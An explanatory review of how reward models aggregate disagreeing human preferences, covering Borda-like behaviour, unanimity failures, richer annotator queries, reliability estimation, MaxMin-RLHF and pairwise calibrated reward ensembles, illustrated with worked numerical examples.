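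For each model, the proof uses enough responses to exhaust the model's flexibility, so the best fit to the disputed comparisons also determines how the model scores two nearly identical responses that everyone ranks the same way. This construction uses 112 responses for a polynomial of degree 10, 1,683 for a network with 10 hidden units, and about 100 billion for a network with 4,096. Smaller counterexamples may exist. The proofs show that flexibility alone can't guarantee unanimity, but they don't show that a large network would violate it on an ordinary dataset.

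More flexible features also expose disagreements that no set of scores can represent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's excess loss, compared with a perfect prediction of how annotators divide on each pair, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^*=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

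Here $\bar p$ is the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, $\tilde p_\phi$ is the average of that share over all pairs with the same features, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ is the share that the model predicts from the difference in rewards. The first part measures what the features don't capture, and the second measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single set of scores.

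Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the model must give them equal rewards, and the whole error is in the first part. If the features distinguish all three, the whole error is in the second part, because no scores can represent a cycle. In both cases, the best prediction is 50% for every pair, so the total error is the same.

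Dong and colleagues measured both parts using synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations. As the number of features grew, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. With ideal fitting and no limit on the rewards, extra features can't raise the lowest achievable total, because the model can give them zero weight. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from limits on the rewards or on how well training fits them. Richer features do let a reward model come closer to the rule its loss implies, but that rule may still be the Borda count, with its faults.

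### Better-balanced comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that a developer can restore unanimity by changing the data instead of the loss. In the linear setting, a comparison is represented by the difference between two lists of features, which has a direction and a length. In the medical example, most differences are long and trade simplicity for thoroughness, and only one short difference improves both.

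A linear reward model satisfies unanimity for a broad class of losses, including Bradley–Terry, if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, and at least two annotators have different priorities. Developers can equalise lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example, this alone puts D back above A. Covering the directions evenly is harder. Developers may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet say how many they would need. A reward model may have thousands of features, and the responses a language model writes probably won't differ equally in every direction.

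Even ideal data doesn't guarantee pairwise majority consistency, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. With two camps, the condition would require the model to switch completely from one camp's priorities to the other's when support crosses 50%. A compromise between them may be better.

### Are these failures rare?

A sceptic could reasonably object that the counterexamples are carefully built and that their errors can be tiny, like the gap of 0.02 between A and D. Unanimity is also rare in a large pool of annotators. Halpern and colleagues accept that it seldom occurs in practice, but argue that a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus. Unanimity is more common when a few principles replace the annotators, as in constitutional AI. One response can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, and a reward model that scores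 the worse one higher is plainly wrong.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence that the failures also occur outside hand-built examples. It proposes an algorithm for linear rewards and reports fewer violations of unanimity and pairwise majority consistency than a linear Bradley–Terry model produces on synthetic and real preference data. But this evidence is still about linear models. Dong and colleagues used features from small sentence encoders and measured prediction error rather than how often a model reversed a unanimous preference.

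Researchers could use existing data to measure how often a large reward model reverses unanimous human preferences. They could take the Community Alignment prompts that ten or more people labelled, keep the pairs on which everyone agreed out of training, and count the reversals. A rate near zero would support the sceptic. A higher rate would need checking, since ten people can agree by chance.

### Responses nobody has compared

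A small error on the training data can become a large one elsewhere. Suppose a new prompt has two responses, E and F. E has 3.1 units of thoroughness and 3 of simplicity, while F has 3 and 1. Every annotator in the medical example would prefer E, but the fitted model scores F higher by 0.50 and predicts that only 38% of people prefer E. Leximax Copeland doesn't prevent this either. Weights of 1 on thoroughness and −0.9 on simplicity also rank the original four responses C, B, D, A, as the rule requires, but they score F well above E.

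To guarantee unanimity for every possible pair in the linear setting, the model's weights must be a mixture of the annotators' own weights, with no annotator counted negatively. Here, that rules out a negative weight on simplicity. Hollender and Kraiczy's uniform data would ensure such a mixture without anyone having to learn what each annotator values. Alternatively, a developer could estimate each annotator's weights and average them, but this would take more than one label per person.

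Both methods assume that the features capture everything people care about. If the features don't capture a wrong dose in a new medical answer, the model may predict that everyone will prefer the answer when everyone would reject it. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deeper networks, including the transformers behind current language models. For those models, a developer can use fresh labels to estimate how often unanimity fails on similar prompts, but can't rule out a failure on the next prompt.

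## What a few comparisons per person can reveal

One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent public, where everyone picks between two responses at random, from a divided one, where half the people strongly prefer one response and half the other. Asking the same people again can distinguish them, because indifferent people repeat their answers only half the time. Researchers have recently worked out how much more a few answers per person can reveal, and how many people a developer would need to ask.

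### Equal win rates, unequal welfare

Many developers would like a model to maximise utilitarian welfare, the average value that people place on its responses. Halpern and colleagues explain why win rates don't determine this average. A function called the link converts the difference in value that someone places on responses A and B into their chance of choosing A. In the Bradley–Terry model, the link is the logistic curve, which flattens out as the difference grows. Someone who values A 5 units more than B chooses it 99.3% of the time, and a difference of 50 units would add only 0.7 percentage points.

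| Public | Value of A minus value of B | A's win rate | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | +0.35 for everyone | 59% | +0.35 |
| Divided | +1 for 80% of people, −5 for 20% | 59% | −0.20 |

Welfare is higher with A in the united public and with B in the divided one, but both publics produce the same labels. A linear link between value and choice would solve the problem. If the chance of choosing A were 50% plus one-twelfth of the difference in value, A's win rate would be 53% in the united public and 48% in the divided one. But the link can't be linear for all differences, because the probability would eventually exceed 100%. A well-chosen rule can limit the worst-case loss of welfare, known as distortion, but can't eliminate it.

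### Learning the average from one answer each

Asking about many different pairs of responses can supply some of the missing information. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) return to the linear setting, where each annotator values a response by a weighted sum of its features. They assume that each annotator's weights form a vector of length 1, and that the developer can produce two responses whose features differ in any direction it chooses. Under these assumptions, one comparison per annotator is enough to learn the public's average weights, and therefore the average value of every response.

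For each annotator $i$, the developer draws a random direction $q_i$ and shows her two responses whose features differ in that direction. She either accepts the change or rejects it. The estimate of the average weights is the rescaled sum of the accepted directions:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{c_d\,T}\sum_{i\,\text{accepts}} q_i$$

Here $T$ is the number of annotators, $d$ is the number of features, and $c_d$ is a constant close to $1/\sqrt{2\pi d}$. An annotator who cares only about thoroughness accepts every change that adds thoroughness, whatever it does to simplicity. Averaged over many directions, the accepted changes point towards thoroughness because their effects on simplicity cancel out.

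In the college chatbot example, mentioning the grant took one unit of value from 80% of users and gave ten to each of the other 20%. Suppose the low-income students put a weight of 1 on grant information, while the other users put −0.1 on it and nearly all their weight on brevity. If asked only about the grant, users still vote 80–20 against mentioning it. But questions that trade grant information against brevity reveal how little most users mind the mention, and the average weight on grant information is 0.12 in its favour.

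This depends heavily on assuming that everyone's weights have the same length, which puts all annotators on a common scale. That assumption would be false if the 20% in the table above felt everything five times as strongly as other people.

The number of annotators needed is proportional to the number of features. Based on the variance of the estimate, reducing the typical error in the average weights to 0.1 takes about 3,100 annotators with 10 features and 1.3 million with 4,096.

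### What a second comparison adds

The average doesn't show how unequally people benefit. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the public and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. One way to express this preference is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Ge and colleagues call the result risk-adjusted welfare.

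One comparison per annotator isn't enough for this kind of objective. If half the public has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, every question splits 50–50, whatever the weights are. The developer then can't even tell whether people are divided over thoroughness or humour.

Two comparisons per annotator can show whether thoroughness or humour divides the public, even if the two questions are different. Suppose that, for each question, annotators choose between a more thorough response and a less thorough one, with small, unrelated differences in humour. If thoroughness divides the public, half the annotators choose the more thorough response both times and half choose the less thorough one both times. If humour divides the public, only about a quarter choose the more thorough response both times, averaged over many such pairs of questions. Halpern and colleagues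 report that Chidambaram and colleagues found the same contrast between one comparison and two when annotators answer with Bradley–Terry noise.

Ge and colleagues also prove that two comparisons per annotator identify the entire distribution of weights, given unlimited annotators. With a finite number, how well the developer can estimate the distribution depends on how much detail it wants. Statisticians describe a distribution by its moments, starting with the average and the spread, then finer details such as lopsidedness. Estimating the spread still requires a number of annotators roughly proportional to the number of features. But halving the guaranteed error in risk-adjusted welfare takes sixteen times as many annotators, compared with four times for average welfare.

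Finer details are much harder to estimate when each person answers only two questions. With 10 features, the bound on the number of annotators needed to estimate the third moment contains a factor of 100 if each answers three questions and about 285 billion if each answers two. These are upper limits, and a better method might need far fewer people. The developer might also want a small set of responses from which each person can choose a favourite. If nobody values a response at more than 1 and the developer tolerates an error of 0.1, the proof uses the first 200 moments, which could not be estimated from any realistic dataset.

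A single graded answer can replace the second comparison. If annotators are asked whether they strongly prefer a response, half the divided public will say yes and nobody in the indifferent public will. Ge and colleagues prove that one such answer per annotator identifies the whole distribution for almost any threshold of "strongly", but they don't estimate how many annotators this takes. The proof also assumes that everyone uses the same threshold, while real annotators may differ in what they call strong. Still, the result suggests that the developers who reduced Anthropic's eight-point scale to a binary choice may have discarded the information they needed to detect a divided public.

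### Best-of-three questions

A developer can also learn more by showing a person three responses at once and asking which is best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies what these choices reveal about which responses appeal to the same people. In its model, the values a random person places on the responses follow a joint bell curve, with an average for each response and a correlation for each pair.

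Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations. Suppose responses A, B and C have the same average value. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations are. If people's values for the three responses are unrelated, each wins a third of the best-of-three votes. But if A and B are paraphrases that people value almost identically, C wins about half of the votes, while A and B win about a quarter each. Best-of-three votes could therefore help a developer find near-copies without first deciding how to measure the similarity of two texts.

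Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three answers determine all the averages and correlations, up to changes that affect nobody's choices. The number of answers their estimation method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and they show that no method can do much better. Their bound on this number also grows steeply when some orderings of three responses are rare. Even in the most favourable case, where all six orderings are equally common, the factor that depends on the orderings is more than $10^{18}$, so the bound can't be used to decide how much data to buy.

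They then tested how well different models predict a person's choice between two items from her ranking of four others. In one simulation with equal averages and strong correlations, a model trained on best-of-three answers was right 79% of the time, while the same kind of model trained on pairs did no better than chance. The differences were much smaller with real ratings of jokes, films and sushi. On the more complete of the two sushi datasets, the best-of-three model was right 68% of the time, against 65% for the pairwise version and 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations. On most of the film data, the best-of-three model did about as well as the standard model.

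Correlations mattered more when the researchers chose a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the standard model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The best-of-three model picked sea urchin and ordinary tuna, and more people found their favourite on that menu. Correlations could also matter more when a chatbot offers a choice of drafts, though the study didn't use model responses.

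The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets already contain judgements of several responses at once. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert such rankings into pairs, which loses the information about correlations if training then treats the pairs as unrelated.

### Noise, ties and lasting disagreement

A 50–50 result can come from indifference, a divided public, or people whose weak preferences change from day to day. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of question can distinguish these cases.

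| Public | A's share on a forced choice | Same answer when asked again | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable preferences | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting disagreement | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Ties | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer could average out changeable preferences, might personalise the model where disagreement lasts, and should probably ask a better question where people see a tie. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from anonymous annotators' forced choices which of these responses is right. Repeated questions identify lasting disagreement, and the option to abstain identifies ties. A developer needs both to distinguish all three cases.

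Repeats work through a simple relationship. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two different annotators disagree on a pair and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator contradicts herself, then

$$D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the variance between people's average answers, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. On a pair that splits 70–30, two annotators disagree 42% of the time. If individual annotators also contradict themselves 42% of the time, the split is all noise. If they contradict themselves 20% of the time, about half of the disagreement is lasting.

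Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% for the well-known HH-RLHF dataset. By this calculation, most of that disagreement is lasting if annotators would contradict themselves 10% of the time, but hardly any of it is at 35%. The public version can't show which is closer to the truth, because its labels are anonymous. Community Alignment's prompts with ten or more annotators can show how often people disagree with each other, but estimating how often they contradict themselves would still require asking the same people the same questions again.

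Making this diagnosis for each pair of responses would take a large number of labels. Suppose a developer sets cut-offs for how much lasting disagreement and how many ties call for action, and the true figures lie 0.1 away from them. For 95% confidence about a single pair, the guarantee requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 1,000 answers with the option to abstain. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds, and only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably identified the right action. A developer would do better to estimate these rates for types of prompt, such as medical or political ones, than for individual pairs.

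All of the data were synthetic, and the theory assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from her stable views. Real annotators may remember and repeat their first answer, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. Someone who always clicks the response on the left will also seem perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the order. An option to abstain lets careless annotators avoid making comparisons. Lasting disagreement isn't necessarily a difference in values, because people can consistently misread a question.

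### When a minority looks unreliable

A developer could instead try to estimate each annotator's reliability from her agreement with the rest of the data. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this while also learning the rewards. They assume that annotator $s$ prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r(y)-r(z))\big)$$

where all annotators share the same rewards $r$, and $\beta_s$ is a reliability between −1 and 1. An ideal annotator has a reliability of 1, someone who clicks at random has 0, and an "adversarial" annotator, who tends to give the opposite of the right answer, has −1. The algorithm alternates between estimating reliabilities from the current rewards and estimating rewards from the current reliabilities.

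In one test, participants judged which of two photographed people was older. The method put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, barely more than the 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. In a smaller test on the difficulty of reading passages, the method scored 69.6% and the ordinary fit 68.0%. The benefit was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the photograph data. Their method remained accurate as spammers rose to 44% of the pool, while the ordinary fit got much worse.

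Age has a true answer, so people who consistently say the opposite are wrong, but on a question of values they may just hold a minority view. Suppose 80% of annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose B 90% of the time. Overall, 74% of labels favour A, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts A's reward 1.05 above B's. The reliability model can fit the same data perfectly by giving the minority a reliability of −1 and setting the reward difference at 2.20. It then counts each minority label as a vote for the response that the annotator rejected, so the minority's preference for B increases A's estimated lead.

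A minority that disagrees with the majority only some of the time does slightly better. If its members agree with the majority on half the prompts and disagree on the other half, and the differences in reward are similar throughout, the formula gives them a reliability of about 0. The method then ignores their labels on every prompt, just as it would ignore random clicks. The comparisons alone can't even show which group is adversarial, because reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability fits the labels equally well. Which group the method treats as right therefore depends on the starting values or some other assumption.

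This follows from the model's formula and was not measured. But the artificial adversaries in the experiments gave inverted answers, the same labels that an honest minority with opposite views would give. A method that assumes one set of rewards cannot distinguish the two groups.

A developer could measure reliability by repeating questions with the order of responses swapped and checking whether each annotator gives the same answer. This would not penalise anyone for holding unusual values. In the example above, minority and majority annotators both repeat their answers 82% of the time, while someone clicking at random does so 50% of the time.

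### Hard comparisons and response times

Self-consistency still doesn't show that an annotator noticed what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are close in value from pairs whose difference is hard to see. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

$$\eta+\beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value on careful reflection, $\beta$ is the attention that the annotator gives to it, and $\eta$ is a bias towards, say, the longer response. With no bias, full attention to a difference of 0.3 gives a 57–43 split, and so does one-tenth of that attention to a difference of 3. A fluent medical answer with a wrong dose could therefore look nearly as good as the correct one. Buying more labels is an expensive remedy, because one-tenth of the attention means that the developer needs about a hundred times as many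 labels to learn which response is better.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking that everyone would agree on after careful reading. Suppose A is the best response and C the worst. A's advantages are subtle, so it beats each of B and C only 52% of the time. C's faults compared with B are obvious, so B beats C 62% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, even though the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Xing proves that, in general, no estimation method can separate value, attention and bias using ordinary comparison data.

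Response times might provide some of the missing information, since people often decide faster when the difference is large. Halpern and colleagues mention them as an easily collected signal of how strongly annotators feel. Xing found that response times in a dataset of perceptual comparisons contained information about the size of the difference that the choices alone did not. But comparing two long answers differs from judging a simple image, because the time will also depend on the answers' length and the annotator's reading speed. An annotator who misses a wrong dose in one of the answers may also decide quickly and confidently.

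### The price of richer questions

Asking each annotator a second question can be cheap. If recruiting an annotator costs as much as 100 labels, a second comparison raises the cost per person by about 1%. PRISM and Community Alignment already contain far more than two answers from most annotators. Ge and colleagues observe that developers typically don't keep annotator identifiers, so for many of them the cheapest improvement would be to record which labels came from the same person. Best-of-three questions cost more because annotators have to read a third response. Exact repeats use up labels without covering anything new, so a developer could limit them to a small sample.

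It is less clear whether the theory applies to real annotators. Developers cannot always produce two responses that differ only in the direction they choose. For example, asking for a more thorough answer usually yields a longer one too, so a preference for thoroughness would be hard to separate from a preference for length. Ge and colleagues list learning from a restricted set of questions as an open problem. Their main results also assume that annotators always choose the response they value more, though the researchers say the results for several comparisons per person extend to noisy answers.

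Even unlimited comparisons would not show how strongly one person feels compared with another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who answers consistently appears to have stronger preferences than someone who wavers, but she may just be paying more attention. In the perceptual data Xing examined, people varied sixfold in how sharply their choices responded to a given difference. A developer who treated consistency as strength of feeling could give the most attentive person six times the weight of the least attentive, even if both cared equally about the outcome.

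## Several reward models: MaxMin-RLHF and calibrated ensembles

A single reward model turns every disagreement into one score. A developer can instead fit several reward models, one for each body of opinion. This preserves more information about who wants what, but someone still has to decide how the chatbot should use it. The developer could train a single policy that protects whichever group does worst, keep a mix of policies in proportion to the public's views, or even give each user her own policy.

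### Why one reward fails divergent groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed the first option in early 2024 and tested it on small models that are now long out of date. They start with a proof about the pooled reward. Suppose 90% of a minority prefer response A to B, but only 20% of the majority do, and the minority supplies a fifth of the labels. The pooled labels then show 34% support for A. This is 14 points from the majority's figure and 56 points from the minority's, which is the 70-point gap between the groups multiplied by the majority's 80% share. The general result sets a minimum for the error in the reward model's parameters:

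$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^*$ are the pooled parameters, $\phi_u^*$ are those that fit group $u$, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the labels, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features. A second theorem extends this to the trained policy. The smaller and more distinctive a group is, the further the trained policy falls short of that group's ideal policy, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't help.

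Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but its benchmark is a policy made for one group alone. No single policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF trains, can meet that benchmark for two groups that want opposite things. The theorem therefore supports separate policies at least as much as separate reward models.

### Raising the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes her labels most probable, refits each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. It needs to know which labels came from the same person, but nothing else about her. Policy training then maximises

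$$\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward. This follows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges an outcome by the welfare of the worst-off.

The egalitarian and utilitarian choices can differ. In the college chatbot example, mentioning a grant gives ten units of value to each low-income student and takes one unit from each of the others.

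| Policy | Low-income students (20%) | Other students (80%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grant out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mention the grant | 10 | −1 | 1.2 | −1 |

The utilitarian choice is to mention the grant. The worst-group rule leaves it out, to spare the richer students a small loss.

That result depends on the zeros in the first row. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward within a group, so subtracting 20 from both of the low-income students' figures would fit their labels equally well. Those students would then be the worst-off group under either policy, and the rule would select the policy that mentions the grant. A developer could instead set each group's reward for the starting model to zero, so that the rule compares improvements. But if the starting model mentions the grant half the time, the rule will keep it at half, because any change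 would leave one group worse off. The labels don't show which convention is right.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point. Under weak assumptions, weighted averages are the only ways of combining the groups' rewards that rank responses identically for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. This rules out the worst-group objective. They favour an average that counts every user equally, but accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

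### Experiments with unequal groups

In the smaller of two experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. They created labels for a majority (80%) who preferred positive reviews and a minority (20%) who preferred short ones. With one reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews but not to keep them short. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so the test doesn't show what happens when the groups' preferences conflict.

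The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. When the two groups supplied equal numbers of labels, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, its accuracy on the second group's choices fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by the preferences of the first and second group in each pair.

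| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Because MaxMin-RLHF's own reward models appear to come from evenly split groups, the middle column is a fairer comparison than the last, where the method looks very good. In the middle column, its advantage for the second group is 8, 2 and 3 points. However, the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a typical error of about seven points. The experiment shows clearly that unbalanced labels hurt the smaller group, but it is weak evidence that the worst-group objective itself helps. The algorithm also sorted all the simulated annotators correctly within four rounds, though real people contradict themselves more than GPT-4 does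 when it follows a written description of a preference.

### Small groups and invented ones

The worst-group rule is inclusive in one respect, because a group that loses every vote can still direct the training, whether it makes up 40% of annotators or 2%. But the algorithm has to identify the group first. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that one comparison per person is not enough even to tell which response an egalitarian rule would choose.

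Several comparisons per person may not be enough either. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of annotators, and the algorithm already has the right reward model for each group. On disputed prompts, people give their own group's answer 80% of the time. With five disputed comparisons each, about 6% of people match the other group better and end up in its cluster. The majority is so large that its misplaced members outnumber the real minority members in the minority's cluster by three to one. The minority's reward model will then learn mostly from majority members.

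Even when the developer knows which group each person belongs to, a small group supplies few labels. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with different group sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share of the labels shrank, and the two groups came close to parity only when that share reached about 20%. The error in a group's reward model falls with the square root of the group's number of labels, so the model for a group with 2% of the labels has about seven times the error of the model for the other 98%.

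Mukherjee and colleagues learn a few traits from everyone's labels and use each group's own labels only to estimate how much that group values each trait. If ten traits can replace 4,096 features, a small group's labels have to determine only ten weights instead of thousands. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF. The method works best when a minority cares about the same things as other people but to different degrees. If only the minority has a concern, the shared data may contain too little evidence of it for the method to learn it as a trait.

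Noise is another problem. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences imply the most evenly spread policy. That description also fits people who click at random, since their labels favour nothing in particular. The same difficulty affects group-robust Direct Preference Optimization, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of training methods, states its objective as

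$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{g} w_g\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\big[\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $w_g$ is the weight on group $g$, and the weights add up to 1. No policy can bring the expected loss on random clicks below 0.69, the loss for a coin toss. A careless group could therefore keep most of the weight throughout training, at the expense of groups whose preferences the model could learn.

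People could also exploit the rule. A group using a few dozen accounts could pretend to have a preference that ordinary answers never satisfy. If the algorithm put those accounts in a separate group, that group would be the worst-off, and the training would aim to satisfy it. Researchers have since proved that annotators can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF by misreporting their preferences.

### Adaptive weights and minimum standards

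Most later methods aim for a compromise between maximising the average reward and maximising the minimum. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared training on the lowest, average and highest group reward with a rule that adapts the groups' weights during training. In the federated setting, each group keeps its own data and shares only its evaluations. Training on the highest reward could raise the average at the expense of marginalised groups. The worst-off group did better under the adaptive rule than under the plain average.

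*APPA* (2026) also found that, on survey questions from eight countries, the worst-off group scored higher with adaptive weights than with the worst-group objective, which is meant to help that group. Training on the lowest reward did make results fairly equal across groups, but results can be equal because a model serves every group badly. Both studies scored models on how well they matched groups' recorded preferences, such as survey answers, which may not predict how satisfied people would be with a chatbot.

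Another compromise is to set a minimum standard for each group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes rules that maximise average welfare within limits on the harm to any person or group, and treats protection of the worst-off as a special case. In the grant example, a limit of two units of loss per group would allow the chatbot to mention the grant. Ding and colleagues apply the same idea to buying human labels. They prove that a developer gets the best average quality by first buying just enough labels to bring each group to its minimum, then spending the rest of the budget wherever the simulated labels are worst.

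Someone still has to set the minimum. Shapira and colleagues suggest postponing such choices by training a small portfolio of policies that stays close to optimal under a wide range of rules. Decision-makers can then compare the policies before committing to a definition of welfare.

### Learning the average across groups

Separate reward models are also useful to a developer who wants the utilitarian average. Pooled training doesn't produce that average, because it ranks responses by Borda score, which depends on the alternatives in the data. Shirali and colleagues checked 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them, and the top choice in 136. A developer can avoid this by fitting a reward model to each type of user, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the data with the averages. This requires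 training and storing an extra model for each type.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for a way to train the policy directly, without separate reward models. Two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction, because they show how much people differ. If every type of user labels every pair, an exact method exists. Let $\Delta_u$ be the difference in value that type $u$ places on A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are

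$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

We can therefore calculate the sum of the differences, and so their average, from the unanimous pairs. Suppose one type values A two units more than B, and another values B one unit more than A. They both choose A 24% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so the odds that a unanimous pair chose A are about 2.7 to 1, which is $e^{2-1}$.

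This method discards every pair on which the types disagree, which is two-thirds of the data in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that reliably leads to the right policy must also discard those pairs. If ten types were all indifferent, the method would keep only about one pair in 500.

They tested the method by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations respectively. The trained policy's ranking agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary training. But they redrew the three labels for each pair until all three agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

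### Pairwise calibrated rewards

All of these methods need groups, which may not be a good guide to what people want. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They propose an ensemble of reward models that needs neither groups nor annotator identities. Each reward model $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$ and votes for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

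$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y)>r_j(y')\big]-P(y\succ y')\Big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

so that, on average, the vote is close to the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$.

In the earlier example with five annotators, three ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. Two reward models with those rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, reproduce the annotators' split on every pair. An ensemble can also represent a majority cycle.

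Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however large the population. A small opinion poll can work for a similar reason. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen people, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most $1/(4k)$, so with 25 people the typical error would be at most ten percentage points.

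Although a perfectly calibrated ensemble exists, no efficient algorithm can always find one, even with a single prompt and exact preference shares for every pair, unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Halpern and colleagues therefore build an ensemble one reward model at a time. The first model learns from the percentage of annotators who preferred each response, and each later one learns from the remaining errors. After each addition, they adjust all the weights.

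They tested this on four datasets, training eight reward models on each. Three datasets contained human judgements, with about four to eight annotators per pair, and the fourth used scores from other models. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model that only ranks responses, and the gains levelled off at around six.

That baseline always picks the response the majority prefers, even on pairs outside the training data, which is a generous assumption. But it has to predict 100–0 on every pair, so its squared error is 0.09 when people split 70–30. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 70%, but the comparison doesn't account for this. Halpern and colleagues score only the ranking because it largely determines what the trained policy does, which is fair when optimisation turns small differences in reward into near-certainties.

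A developer can train a separate policy on each reward model. The chatbot could then show a user several answers, combine them into one, let the user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, random selection preserves the 60–40 split even when training has made each policy completely one-sided.

### Views that nobody holds

Matching the public's split on every pair of answers doesn't guarantee that each reward model represents a view someone holds. Suppose half the public wants religious answers to questions about both grief and marriage, and the other half wants secular answers to both. One calibrated ensemble has a model that favours religious answers and a model that favours secular ones. Another has a model that favours religious answers about grief and secular answers about marriage, and a model that does the reverse. Both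 ensembles match the 50–50 split on each prompt, but nobody in the public shares the preferences of either model in the second ensemble. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different populations can produce the same pairwise shares, and aim only to match the shares. A developer who lets users pick a policy therefore needs more than matching shares.

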